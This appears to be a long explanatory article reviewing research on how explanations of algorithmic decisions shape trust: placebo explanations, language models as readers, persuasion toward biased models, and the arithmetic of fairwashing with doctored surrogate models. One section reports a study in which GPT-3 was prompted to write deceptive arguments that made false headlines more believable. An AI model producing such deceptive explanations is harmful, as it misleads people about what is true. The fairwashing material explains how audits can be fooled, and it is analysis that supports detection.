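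Trust was lower for the inaccurate scores, but once the researchers controlled for the mismatch with expectations, the accuracy of the score no longer predicted trust. This finding is more tentative than a planned one because they changed their preregistered analysis while writing the paper. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and controlling for that did not change the main results.

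If people lose trust when something clashes with what they expect, that would explain several of the other findings. A highlight on the grass clashes with what everyone knows about recognising cats. A line of lyrics hardly clashes with expectations, because few people are sure what makes a song win. "Because the algorithm calculated it" cannot clash with them, since it makes no claim. It may also do little to build trust, because people already assume that a computer calculated its answer, whereas an empty reason from a person may come across as courtesy.

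This is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared an empty explanation with an implausible one. If it is right, a bank whose model relies on something that sounds absurd could avoid losing trust by sending a letter that explains nothing.

Hunsicker and colleagues also gave half their participants a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score. For the inaccurate scores, the bars were also too low. The researchers hoped participants would spot the error by comparing the bars with the CV. Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants without charts. The researchers suggest that having an explanation may convince people, whatever is in it. We can't tell from their experiment whether this is right, because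 every chart had content, and even false content can persuade people.

### Separating information from reassurance

An experiment can separate the two effects if it has a third group, which receives a placebo explanation. The total effect of a real explanation then splits into two parts:

$$\text{real} - \text{none} = \underbrace{(\text{placebo} - \text{none})}_{\text{effect of presence}} + \underbrace{(\text{real} - \text{placebo})}_{\text{effect of content}}$$

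In the copier experiment, a real reason raised agreement to a small favour by 34 percentage points, of which 33 came from the presence of a reason and 1 from its content. For a large favour, a real reason added 18 points, all from its content. A study that compared only a real reason with no reason would have found that reasons work in both cases and missed this difference. Eiband and colleagues therefore proposed placebo groups for research on explanations. Ooge and colleagues agree, noting that most studies compare an explanation only with no explanation.

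A placebo group is of limited use if researchers only ask people how they feel. The nutrition app's users felt they understood the algorithm after reading the circular explanation that it needed their details because it needed them. Researchers can test whether an explanation has informed people by giving them a task that requires the information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles to compare empty and informative explanations. They recruited about 100 people online to practise two tactics, including the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. When a player made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation with it. A second got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the program had recommended the move. A third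 got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then took a test without help.

The score for a puzzle rewarded both speed and accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Each puzzle required two correct moves, so a player who found both in 30 seconds without a mistake scored 1/√60, or 0.129. The group with informative explanations averaged 0.126 in practice and 0.129 in the test. The group with empty explanations fell from 0.130 to 0.102, equivalent to taking 48 seconds instead of 30. The group with no explanations fell from 0.119 to 0.110. In the test, informative explanations were significantly better than empty ones but not significantly better than none.

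During practice, while the explanations were still on the screen, players who saw empty ones had the highest average performance, significantly above those who saw no explanation. Anyone who measured performance only at that stage would have picked the worst of the three methods. They could not have caught the mistake from satisfaction ratings, which did not differ significantly between the groups. Players also did not rate the informative explanations as more helpful than the empty ones.

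The researchers had also expected any explanation to please people more than none, but it didn't. They suspect that the explanations annoyed players because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Their analysis excluded test attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371. This removed people who were guessing, but it may also have removed people the explanations had failed to help.

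In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues used the same design with 189 people and a simpler task. Participants chose the age at which an American should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. After each practice question, they saw the right answer. The empty explanations only restated that this age would bring in the most money. The informative ones gave a principle, such as that people who expect to live long should claim later because waiting increases their monthly payments.

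In the test, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. Their advantage over people who had read empty explanations was clear (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over people who had read none was significant only in the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, not in the errors themselves.

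Readers of the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfied with the program that supplied them. A small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough to count as the same. It indicated that the averages were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the program was also unrelated to participants' test scores (correlation −0.07).

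Satisfaction with the practice session was associated with better results, mostly because people who did well were happier with it, whichever explanations they had read. Empty explanations did not make people any more satisfied with the session than no explanations did. Neither study gives much support to the common worry that any explanation will please people more than none. Both support the conclusion that satisfaction ratings cannot be used to distinguish a good explanation from an empty one.

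In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations, which taught a skill. A loan applicant instead needs to know how the bank's model decides. Researchers can test whether a letter explains this by asking people to predict the model's decisions. Suppose the bank gives one group the letter about postcode thresholds, another the letter about debts, and a third the letter about unmet criteria. It then asks all of them whether the model would approve two new applicants who each earn £40,000, one in the north of the city and one in the south. All three groups might give their letters the same rating, but only readers of the postcode letter can work out that the model would approve the northern applicant and refuse the southern one. Readers of the letter about unmet criteria would have to guess, and readers of the letter about debts would look for information that the model ignores.

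### Language models as readers

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied a placebo control to explanations written by language models. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 (both well behind current models), which stood in for people without expertise. A separate model had forecast a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. The readers judged whether each forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30% or by more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

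Participants always saw the forecast, the data behind it, the SHAP scores and figures on the forecasting model's general accuracy. In one condition they also saw a written explanation of the forecast, and in the placebo condition they saw an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.95 with the real one, a significant increase, and to 3.90 with the wrong one, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

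Confidence therefore seems to have depended more on the presence of an explanation than on its relevance. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the task may have been close to impossible. The forecast was off by 5% to 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so giving this answer every time would have scored 0.483, slightly better than the models did in any condition. An explanation can hardly improve the answers if the available information does not settle the question. It is also unclear how far the result applies to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people more, but did not test this.

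The table splits the main results into the effect of presence and the effect of content.

| Study and measure | None | Placebo | Real | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, small favour granted | 60% | 93% | 94% | +33 points | +1 point |
| Langer and colleagues, large favour granted | 24% | 24% | 42% | 0 | +18 points |
| Eiband and colleagues, salad chosen, out of 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
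| Lukassen and colleagues, confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Lukassen and colleagues, accuracy | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.479 | +0.008 | +0.021 |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 | −0.008 | +0.027 |
| Shymanski and colleagues, pension test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 | +0.18 | −0.53 |

Several of these differences are too small or uncertain to mean much alone. But the presence of an explanation mattered most when people did a small favour, followed a low-risk recommendation or (in the case of the language models) reported confidence. In measures of performance, it had little effect or did slight harm, and any benefit came from the explanation's content.

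### Choosing the placebo and the test cases

The split also depends on what the placebo is. Shymanski and colleagues used sentences that repeated known facts, and they argue that random or false explanations are different and generally unsuitable as a baseline. An explanation borrowed from another case, as in the electricity study, contains false statements about the case at hand, but it matches the real explanation in length, style and fluency. The maths website's placebo was a single sentence, while its real explanation had several sentences and a chart, so some of the apparent effect of content may have come from the chart's looks. A thorough test of the bank's letters could include both an empty letter and a letter written for another applicant.

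Researchers disagree about using placebo explanations outside experiments. Eiband and colleagues thought an empty explanation might serve as a stopgap when an app does not yet know enough about a new user to give a real one. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because the pupils in their study rated the site's integrity lowest when they saw the empty explanation, although the difference from the group without explanations was not significant. Stating plainly that no explanation is available yet would avoid the problem.

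The choice of test cases also matters. In another of the electricity experiments, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the recent consumption figures so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high, which made the forecasts wrong. They then asked the language models whether each forecast was reliable. The models flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had used the corrupted figures, and this made bad forecasts look reasonable. On uncorrupted weeks, the models recognised 98% of forecasts as reliable with explanations and 95% without. A bank that tested its letters only on ordinary applications could miss an effect like this, so it should also test some with an obvious error, such as an income with a digit missing.

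## Can an explanation persuade people to accept an unfair or false output?

The bank could send applicant 7 the letter about debts instead of an empty one. He might then accept a refusal that he would have contested if he had known about the postcode rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this kind of persuasion on people with legal training, using a model for bail decisions.

### The bail experiment

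After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, including whether each had fled or committed another crime. They recruited 47 law students, whom they describe as domain experts. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest reported some familiarity. The students first said which of 37 features a model should and should not use. Race and gender were clearly the most common choices to exclude, and previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court were the most common to include.

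The researchers then built a model that did the reverse by using race and gender and ignoring both features the students wanted. One of its rules rated African American men who did not pay rent as risky. They also made three explanations of the model with nearly equal fidelity, so that any difference in trust would come from their content.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model, which was itself a set of readable rules, or one explanation, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

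| What participants saw | Race and gender listed? | Jail terms and missed court dates listed? | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

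Participants who saw the most reassuring explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. Most of the difference came from leaving out race and gender. Listing jail terms and missed court dates did not increase trust when the explanation also listed race and gender. The reasons participants wrote down also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

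With about ten people in each condition, 9.1% is probably one person out of 11. If one more person in that group had trusted the model, the ratio would have been about five. The gap is still much too large to explain by chance. A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the model for the study and participants answered a hypothetical question about a page of rules, whereas a court choosing a real system would presumably ask for more.

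Lakkaraju and Bastani judged the model by students' reactions rather than by its parity gap, so their experiment cannot show whether students objected to discrimination or only to seeing the words "race" and "gender".

### Same recommendations, different highlights

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closer to separating the two. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same model recommendation for each biography. One group also saw highlights on job-related words, such as "research" and "students", and another on words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband", "dance" and "engineering". A third group saw no highlights.

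Both sets of highlights were faithful. The researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed. Eight recommendations were right. The six wrong ones all followed the stereotype, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

People who saw job-related highlights rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 among people who saw gendered highlights, although the two models had made identical mistakes about the same people. Some difference was reasonable, because one model did rely on gendered words and one of the three rating questions was whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words.

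People acted on this impression. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. The extra overrides were no more likely to correct mistakes. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that override rates differed by 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of highlights, with no gain in accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not significant.

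The highlights did change how errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male ones. Gendered highlights cut that gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants labeled more women as professors, whether or not they were. Job-related highlights looked fairer but widened the gap, so they led to less fair decisions even though every highlight was accurate.

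A sensitive attribute in an explanation is also an unreliable sign that the model is unfair. Schoeffer and colleagues point to real cases in which using race or gender as an input left the disadvantaged group better off. They also cite research in which people objected less to the use of such attributes after learning it made error rates more equal. Someone who rejects every model whose explanation mentions race could reject the fairer of two models.

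### When the explanation lists a proxy

If people look for sensitive attributes by name, they should miss discrimination that works through a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 350 people and loan records from the lending site Prosper. They added an invented gender or university to each record and trained models that penalised either women or graduates of women's colleges. In each batch of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

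Participants made their own predictions after seeing the model's. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Charts that included gender made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, but charts that included the university instead had no significant effect on their view of the model's fairness.

In both versions, people with charts predicted that fewer of the women would repay than people without charts did. Noticing the bias was evidently not enough to make people correct it. Some participants treated the model's low score for a women's college as information about the college, and one wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

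The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule, a common test for discrimination that requires the acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the other group's. They also told some participants which universities had mostly female students. Among people with charts of the university model, this information lowered the model's fairness ratings and raised the acceptance rate for women. One participant still defended the model, saying that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." Even after the warning, people with these charts did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had received neither a chart nor a warning, so the warning seems only to have undone the harm from the charts.

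*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a formal way to spot such cases. An explanation is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it leaves out the sensitive attribute but all the real people it applies to have the same value of that attribute. In the invented city, "you live in the south and earn less than £45,000" does not mention race, but it applies only to members of group B. The applicant who receives this letter cannot run the test because he would need to know the race of everyone else the reason applies to.

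### Accurate information that hides the bias

An explanation can also distract people from a sensitive attribute that is in plain view. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a very crude discriminatory model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which is high but still below the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

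The researchers showed each of 83 people the profiles of eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. One group saw little else. A second also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Unlike the circular sentences in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, the information had plenty of content, but it didn't explain the predictions.

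People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

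In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in each of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing, and only three people partly did. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." Correll and colleagues suspect that displaying every feature in the data led people to assume the model used them all. The groups were small, so the differences in how many people spotted the bias are tentative, but the evidence for the effect on agreement is stronger (p = 0.0025).

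### Arguments for false claims

People also ask language models whether something is true, and the explanation they get is then an argument about the world instead of an account of how the model works. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how well such arguments persuade people when the claim is false. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

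For 289 participants, the verdict was a bare "This is true" or "This is false". The other 300 also saw a reason. The researchers had prompted GPT-3, a model now long out of date, to argue both for and against each headline, and had kept only the better arguments. (An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia. One of its illustrations has the answers the wrong way round. It labels as deceptive the explanation that an aircraft's black box is orange, which it is.)

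The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict therefore caused most of the damage, and the explanation made it over 40% worse.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and measured only how far a rating moved. A rating of 4.5 for a true headline can move at most half a point towards the truth but 3.5 points away from it. Danry and colleagues instead suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is.

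People's scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures reasoning skill with questions whose obvious answer is wrong, did not significantly change how much the wrong verdicts affected them, with or without explanations. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). The study did not test what they knew, so they may have been overconfident.

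The quality of the argument did matter for false headlines. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not have established the verdict even if they had been true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, invalid logic did not make deceptive explanations less persuasive.

Readers can spot a gap in an argument from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge to tell whether its premises are true. The same limit would explain much of what happened in the experiments on fairness, because people check which factors an explanation names when that is the only check they can carry out. The law students reacted strongly when race was on the list of factors, but they had no way to tell whether the list was true. Goyal and colleagues' participants recognised gender but usually needed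 help to recognise a women's college as a stand-in for it.

### Explanations that help people notice unfairness

This check does work when the explanation lists the right factors, as it did for the law students who saw race and gender in theirs. Clearer explanations can help too. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies in which 818 people who were not experts in machine learning saw charts from five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. The better people understood a biased loan model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. The researchers then varied the design of the charts and found that this relationship was causal. For example, people detected bias more accurately when the charts explicitly stated the size of each feature's influence.

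Their results also show that presentation affects trust. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart so that people perceived less bias raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was as biased as before and people's understanding barely changed. The questions about bias were mostly about the features, such as whether the model used "potentially discriminating factors", so these studies again measured how people react to a list of features.

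People can also check a decision by comparing it with other cases. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, describes a 2019 study that compared four styles of explanation. Showing similar cases, or showing what would have changed the decision, was better at exposing unequal treatment. Listing every feature's influence, or giving statistics about people in the same demographic group, made participants more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to call it fair. It would help applicant 7, refused on £44,000, to see the case of applicant 3, who got the loan on £41,000 in the north of the city. He could then see that income alone did not explain his refusal, even if he knew nothing about the model.

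A provider can also explain the model's fairness directly. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about bias in the AI's recommendations slightly improved people's decisions and reduced their biases. Although the explanations concerned race, participants' decisions typically showed larger gaps between races than between sexes, which the researchers take as a sign that racial bias may be harder to suppress.

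Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six law students who had not taken part in their main experiment question the bail model. They could ask, for instance, how it made predictions for defendants of different races, and the tool would return an explanation organised by race. Only one of the six would have deployed the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the researchers had set up the tool to give honest answers. A bank that wanted to hide its postcode rule would have no reason to let applicants ask such questions.

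## Why can a fair-looking explanation match an unfair model so closely?

A bank that wants to avoid questions about its model can publish a surrogate model and report its fidelity, which is how often the two agree. The one-line income rule, for example, matched the bank's model on eight applicants out of ten but showed only a third of the bank model's parity gap. This is possible because fidelity depends only on how many applicants the two models disagree about, while the surrogate's parity gap also depends on which group those applicants belong to and whether the surrogate approved or refused them.

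### An honest surrogate and a doctored one

Suppose a larger lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its black-box model approves 600 people from group A (60%) and 400 from group B (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

The lender's analysts build an honest surrogate. In both groups, it reproduces 95% of the model's approvals and approves 5% of the people the model refused. Someone else at the lender prepares a doctored surrogate, whose errors differ by group. In group A, it reproduces 82% of the model's approvals and approves 2% of the people the model refused. In group B, the figures are 98% and 18%.

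| | Honest, group A | Honest, group B | Doctored, group A | Doctored, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approved, surrogate approves | 570 of 600 | 380 of 400 | 492 of 600 | 392 of 400 |
| Model refused, surrogate approves | 20 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 8 of 400 | 108 of 600 |
| Total the surrogate approves | 590 | 410 | 500 | 500 |
| Disagreements with the model | 50 | 50 | 116 | 116 |

The honest surrogate has a fidelity of 95% and a gap of 18 points, so it slightly understates the problem. The doctored one has a fidelity of 88.4% and no gap.

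The two surrogates differ in how much their errors cancel out within each group. In group A, the honest surrogate rejects 30 people the model approves and approves 20 it rejects, so the group loses only ten approvals. Group B gains ten in the same way. The doctored surrogate rejects 108 people in group A whom the model approves and approves only eight it rejects, and does the reverse in group B. It makes just over twice as many errors as the honest surrogate but changes the gap between the groups by ten times as much.

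### How much disagreement does it take to close a gap?

The doctored surrogate makes 32 unnecessary errors. In group A, the eight people who gained approval only offset eight of those who lost it, and in group B, the eight who lost approval only offset eight of those who gained it. Without these errors, the surrogate would disagree with the model on 200 of the 2,000 people. Its fidelity would be 90%, and there would still be no gap.

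No surrogate could do better for this lender. Write *G* for the model's gap and *G*′ for the surrogate's smaller one. To get from *G* to *G*′, the surrogate has to lower the approval rate in group A, raise it in group B, or do some of each, and the two changes must add up to at least *G* − *G*′. Changing a group's approval rate by one percentage point means disagreeing with the model about at least 1% of that group. The cheapest way is to make the whole change in the smaller group, where 1% is the fewest people. If *s* is the smaller group's share of all applicants, then

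$$\text{disagreement} \ge s \times (G - G')$$

A surrogate can therefore close the gap completely by disagreeing with the model on only *s* × *G* of all applicants. This share is small when one group is small. If group B made up 10% of the lender's 2,000 applicants, it would have 200 members, of whom the model approved 80. A surrogate that approved 40 more would raise the group's approval rate to 60%, the same as group A's, and would still agree with the model on 98% of all applicants.

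| Smaller group's share of applicants | Disagreement needed to close a 20-point gap | Highest possible fidelity with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 1% | 99% |

So the smaller a minority is, the easier it is to hide discrimination against it behind high overall fidelity. In the 10% case, the surrogate is wrong about one in five people in the minority, but this barely lowers the overall fidelity.

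In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a closely related theorem about models that predict real outcomes, such as who repays a loan. If such a model has no parity gap, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. The proof works for any yes-or-no label, so the black-box model's decisions can replace the true outcomes, and errors then become disagreements with the black box. Zhao and Gordon also point out that the overall error can be small even if the minority group's error is large.

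The income rule in the invented city reduced the gap with as little disagreement as possible. The city's two groups are equal in size, so cutting the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 requires disagreement on at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants, and the rule disagreed on exactly two out of ten. That was luck in a tiny example. The formula gives a minimum for any surrogate, even one that picks out individuals by name. A readable surrogate has to use general rules, which usually affect some of the wrong people too.

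### What ordinary errors do to the gap

The honest surrogate also made the model look fairer, by two points, although nobody intended it to. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, worked out why. Take one group, and let *p* be the share of its members whom the model approves. Let *T* be the share of those approvals that the surrogate reproduces (its true-positive rate) and *F* the share of the model's refusals that it wrongly approves (its false-positive rate). The surrogate approves people from both sets, so its approval rate *q* in that group is

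$$q = pT + (1-p)F$$

If *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(T - F)$$

The surrogate's gap is the model's gap multiplied by *T* − *F*. For the honest surrogate, that is 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18 points. Because *T* − *F* is less than 1 for any imperfect surrogate, evenly spread errors always make the gap look smaller. A surrogate that reproduced 80% of approvals and wrongly approved 10% of refusals would show a gap of 14 points.

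This shrinkage cannot hide a large gap unless the surrogate matches the model poorly. To remove the gap completely, *T* would have to equal *F*, so the surrogate would be as likely to approve applicants the model refused as those the model approved. For the lender's 2,000 applicants, that would mean a fidelity of 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The doctored surrogate reached the same gap with 88.4% fidelity because its errors were uneven.

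The exception is a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. If a lender approves 10% of group A and 5% of an equally large group B, a surrogate that refuses everyone has no approval gap and a fidelity of 92.5%. Here *T* and *F* are both zero.

When the error rates differ between the groups, two more terms appear:

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(T_B - F_B) + p_A(T_A - T_B) + (1-p_A)(F_A - F_B)$$

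For the doctored surrogate, the first term is 20 × 0.80 = 16 points. The second is 60 × (0.82 − 0.98) = −9.6 points, and the third is 40 × (0.02 − 0.18) = −6.4 points. They cancel exactly. (FRAUD-Detect, the test for fairwashing that Shamsabadi and colleagues propose, looks for such differences in error rates.)

### What is impossible about avoiding fairwashing?

In the same paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues state a theorem that "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible" if the black-box model has a parity gap. The theorem is easy to overstate because they here count as fairwashing any amount by which the surrogate's gap is smaller than the model's, whether or not anyone intended it.

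The result depends on two assumptions. They take it that the surrogate's gap is never larger than the model's, on the grounds that a provider has no reason to publish a surrogate that looks less fair than its model. And the step that shows a shortfall must remain sets the error rates equal in both groups. The shortfall is then

$$(p_A - p_B)(1 + F - T)$$

which is positive unless the surrogate copies the model perfectly, with *T* = 1 and *F* = 0.

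The shortfall can disappear when error rates differ between the groups. Suppose the lender has a third surrogate, which wrongly refuses 30 people and wrongly approves 30 people in each group. It still approves 600 from group A and 400 from group B, so its gap is 20 points, the same as the model's, and its fidelity is 94%. Its error rates differ because 30 people are 5% of the approvals in group A but 7.5% of those in group B. A surrogate can also exaggerate the gap if its errors favour the group that the model favours.

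The theorem does show that a surrogate whose errors are spread evenly will understate the model's gap even if nobody has doctored it, and Shamsabadi and colleagues accept that imperfect fidelity alone can cause unintended fairwashing. A regulator who found a gap of 18 points in a surrogate and 20 in the model would have no evidence of bad faith. If the surrogate had 88% fidelity and showed no gap, the result would be much harder to attribute to evenly spread errors, which would leave a gap of about 15 points.

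### The first demonstrations on real data

The arithmetic shows that a doctored surrogate could exist, but not that anyone can write one as a short list of readable rules. In the 2019 paper that coined the term "fairwashing", Aïvodji and colleagues showed that this is possible for models trained on real data.

The researchers used two datasets often chosen for their known biases. The first covered 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The second covered 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the model predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They compared women with men in the census data and Black with white offenders in the Florida data. Both black-box models were random forests, and the surrogates were rule lists.

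In the first scenario, a group of complainants demands one explanation that covers all its members. Aïvodji and colleagues looked for surrogates with at most half the model's parity gap and reported the one with the highest fidelity.

| Data | Model's parity gap | Surrogate's parity gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Florida recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

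The census result is more worrying than the Florida one. Its list of rules is readable and matches the model's decisions for nine people out of ten, so many people would consider it a good explanation, but it hides more than half the gap. The Florida surrogate gives a different answer from its model for one offender in four, so a careful auditor might reject it regardless of its gap.

In both cases, the surrogate disagreed with the model on more people than hiding the gap required. For the Florida data, cutting the gap from 0.17 to 0.080 required disagreement on at most 4.5% of people, even if the groups were equal in size, but the surrogate disagreed on 25.2%. For the census data, hiding the gap required disagreement on at most 3.6%, and the surrogate disagreed on 9.2%. Some of the extra disagreement probably reflects how poorly a short rule list copies a random forest.

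The researchers also ran FairML, an automated auditing tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output. Sex ranked second in the census model but last in its surrogate, and race fell from fifth in the Florida model to thirteenth in its surrogate. An auditor who ran the tool on the surrogates, trusting them to represent the models, would have concluded that sex and race hardly mattered. In further experiments on the census data, the researchers found fair-looking surrogates for three other kinds of black-box model and under three other measures of fairness.

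### Explaining one decision at a time

A provider has even more freedom when it answers complaints individually, because the surrogate then only has to match the model's decision for one person. Fidelity is therefore either 1 or 0, and most of the limits calculated above no longer apply.

For example, the bank's model in the invented city refused applicant 7, who is from group B and earns £44,000. The only other applicants with incomes within £5,000 of his were applicants 2 and 3 from group A and applicant 6 from group B. The model approved all three, so its approval rate among these four people was 100% for group A and 50% for group B. Suppose the bank tells applicant 7 that it refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000. This rule gives the right output for him, but it would also refuse applicant 3, who earns £41,000. Under the rule, the approval rate is 50% in both groups, so the local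 gap is zero. Applicant 7 can't tell that the rule is wrong about applicant 3, because he doesn't see her case.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on everyone in the disadvantaged groups whom the model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a parity gap above 0.05. These were 2,634 women in the census data and 285 Black offenders in the Florida data. For each person, the researchers looked for a rule list that agreed with the model about that person and was as fair as possible among the neighbours.

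With the most weight on fairness, every one of the 2,634 women had a matching rule list with no parity gap among her neighbours. Each of the 285 Black offenders also had a matching list, which was at most half as unfair as the model. With the least weight on fairness, 92.9% of the women and all of the offenders still had a match.

Demanding more fairness made matches easier to find, probably because all these people had been rejected. A rule that rejects everyone in the neighbourhood treats them all equally and also agrees with the model about the person who complained. Such local explanations would also be hard to catch from the outside, because each person sees only one. Two neighbours could receive contradictory rules and would find out only if they compared letters.

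### New people and new models

In the 2019 experiments, the surrogates for whole groups tended to have slightly lower fidelity on people outside the complainant group, which suggested that each one was partly tailored to the complainants. If so, an auditor could catch a doctored surrogate by testing it on a second group that the provider had never seen. Updating the model might also expose the provider, because the old explanation would no longer fit.

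Aïvodji and colleagues tested both ideas in their 2021 follow-up, and neither worked reliably. They used four datasets, four kinds of black-box model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness, and averaged their results over ten random divisions of the data. Each doctored surrogate took about five minutes to produce on a single processor.

They first confirmed that doctoring worked on the original complainant groups. The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. The fidelity figures hold for every fairness measure, and the last column shows the largest fall in fidelity compared with a surrogate built without a fairness constraint.

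| Data | Groups compared | Models' parity gap | Fidelity of the fairer surrogates | Largest fall in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (48,842 people) | women and men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% | about 2% |
| Portuguese bank marketing (41,175) | aged 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% | under 1% |
| Florida recidivism (6,150) | Black and white | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% | about 13% |
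| Taiwanese credit cards (29,986) | women and men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% | about 5% |

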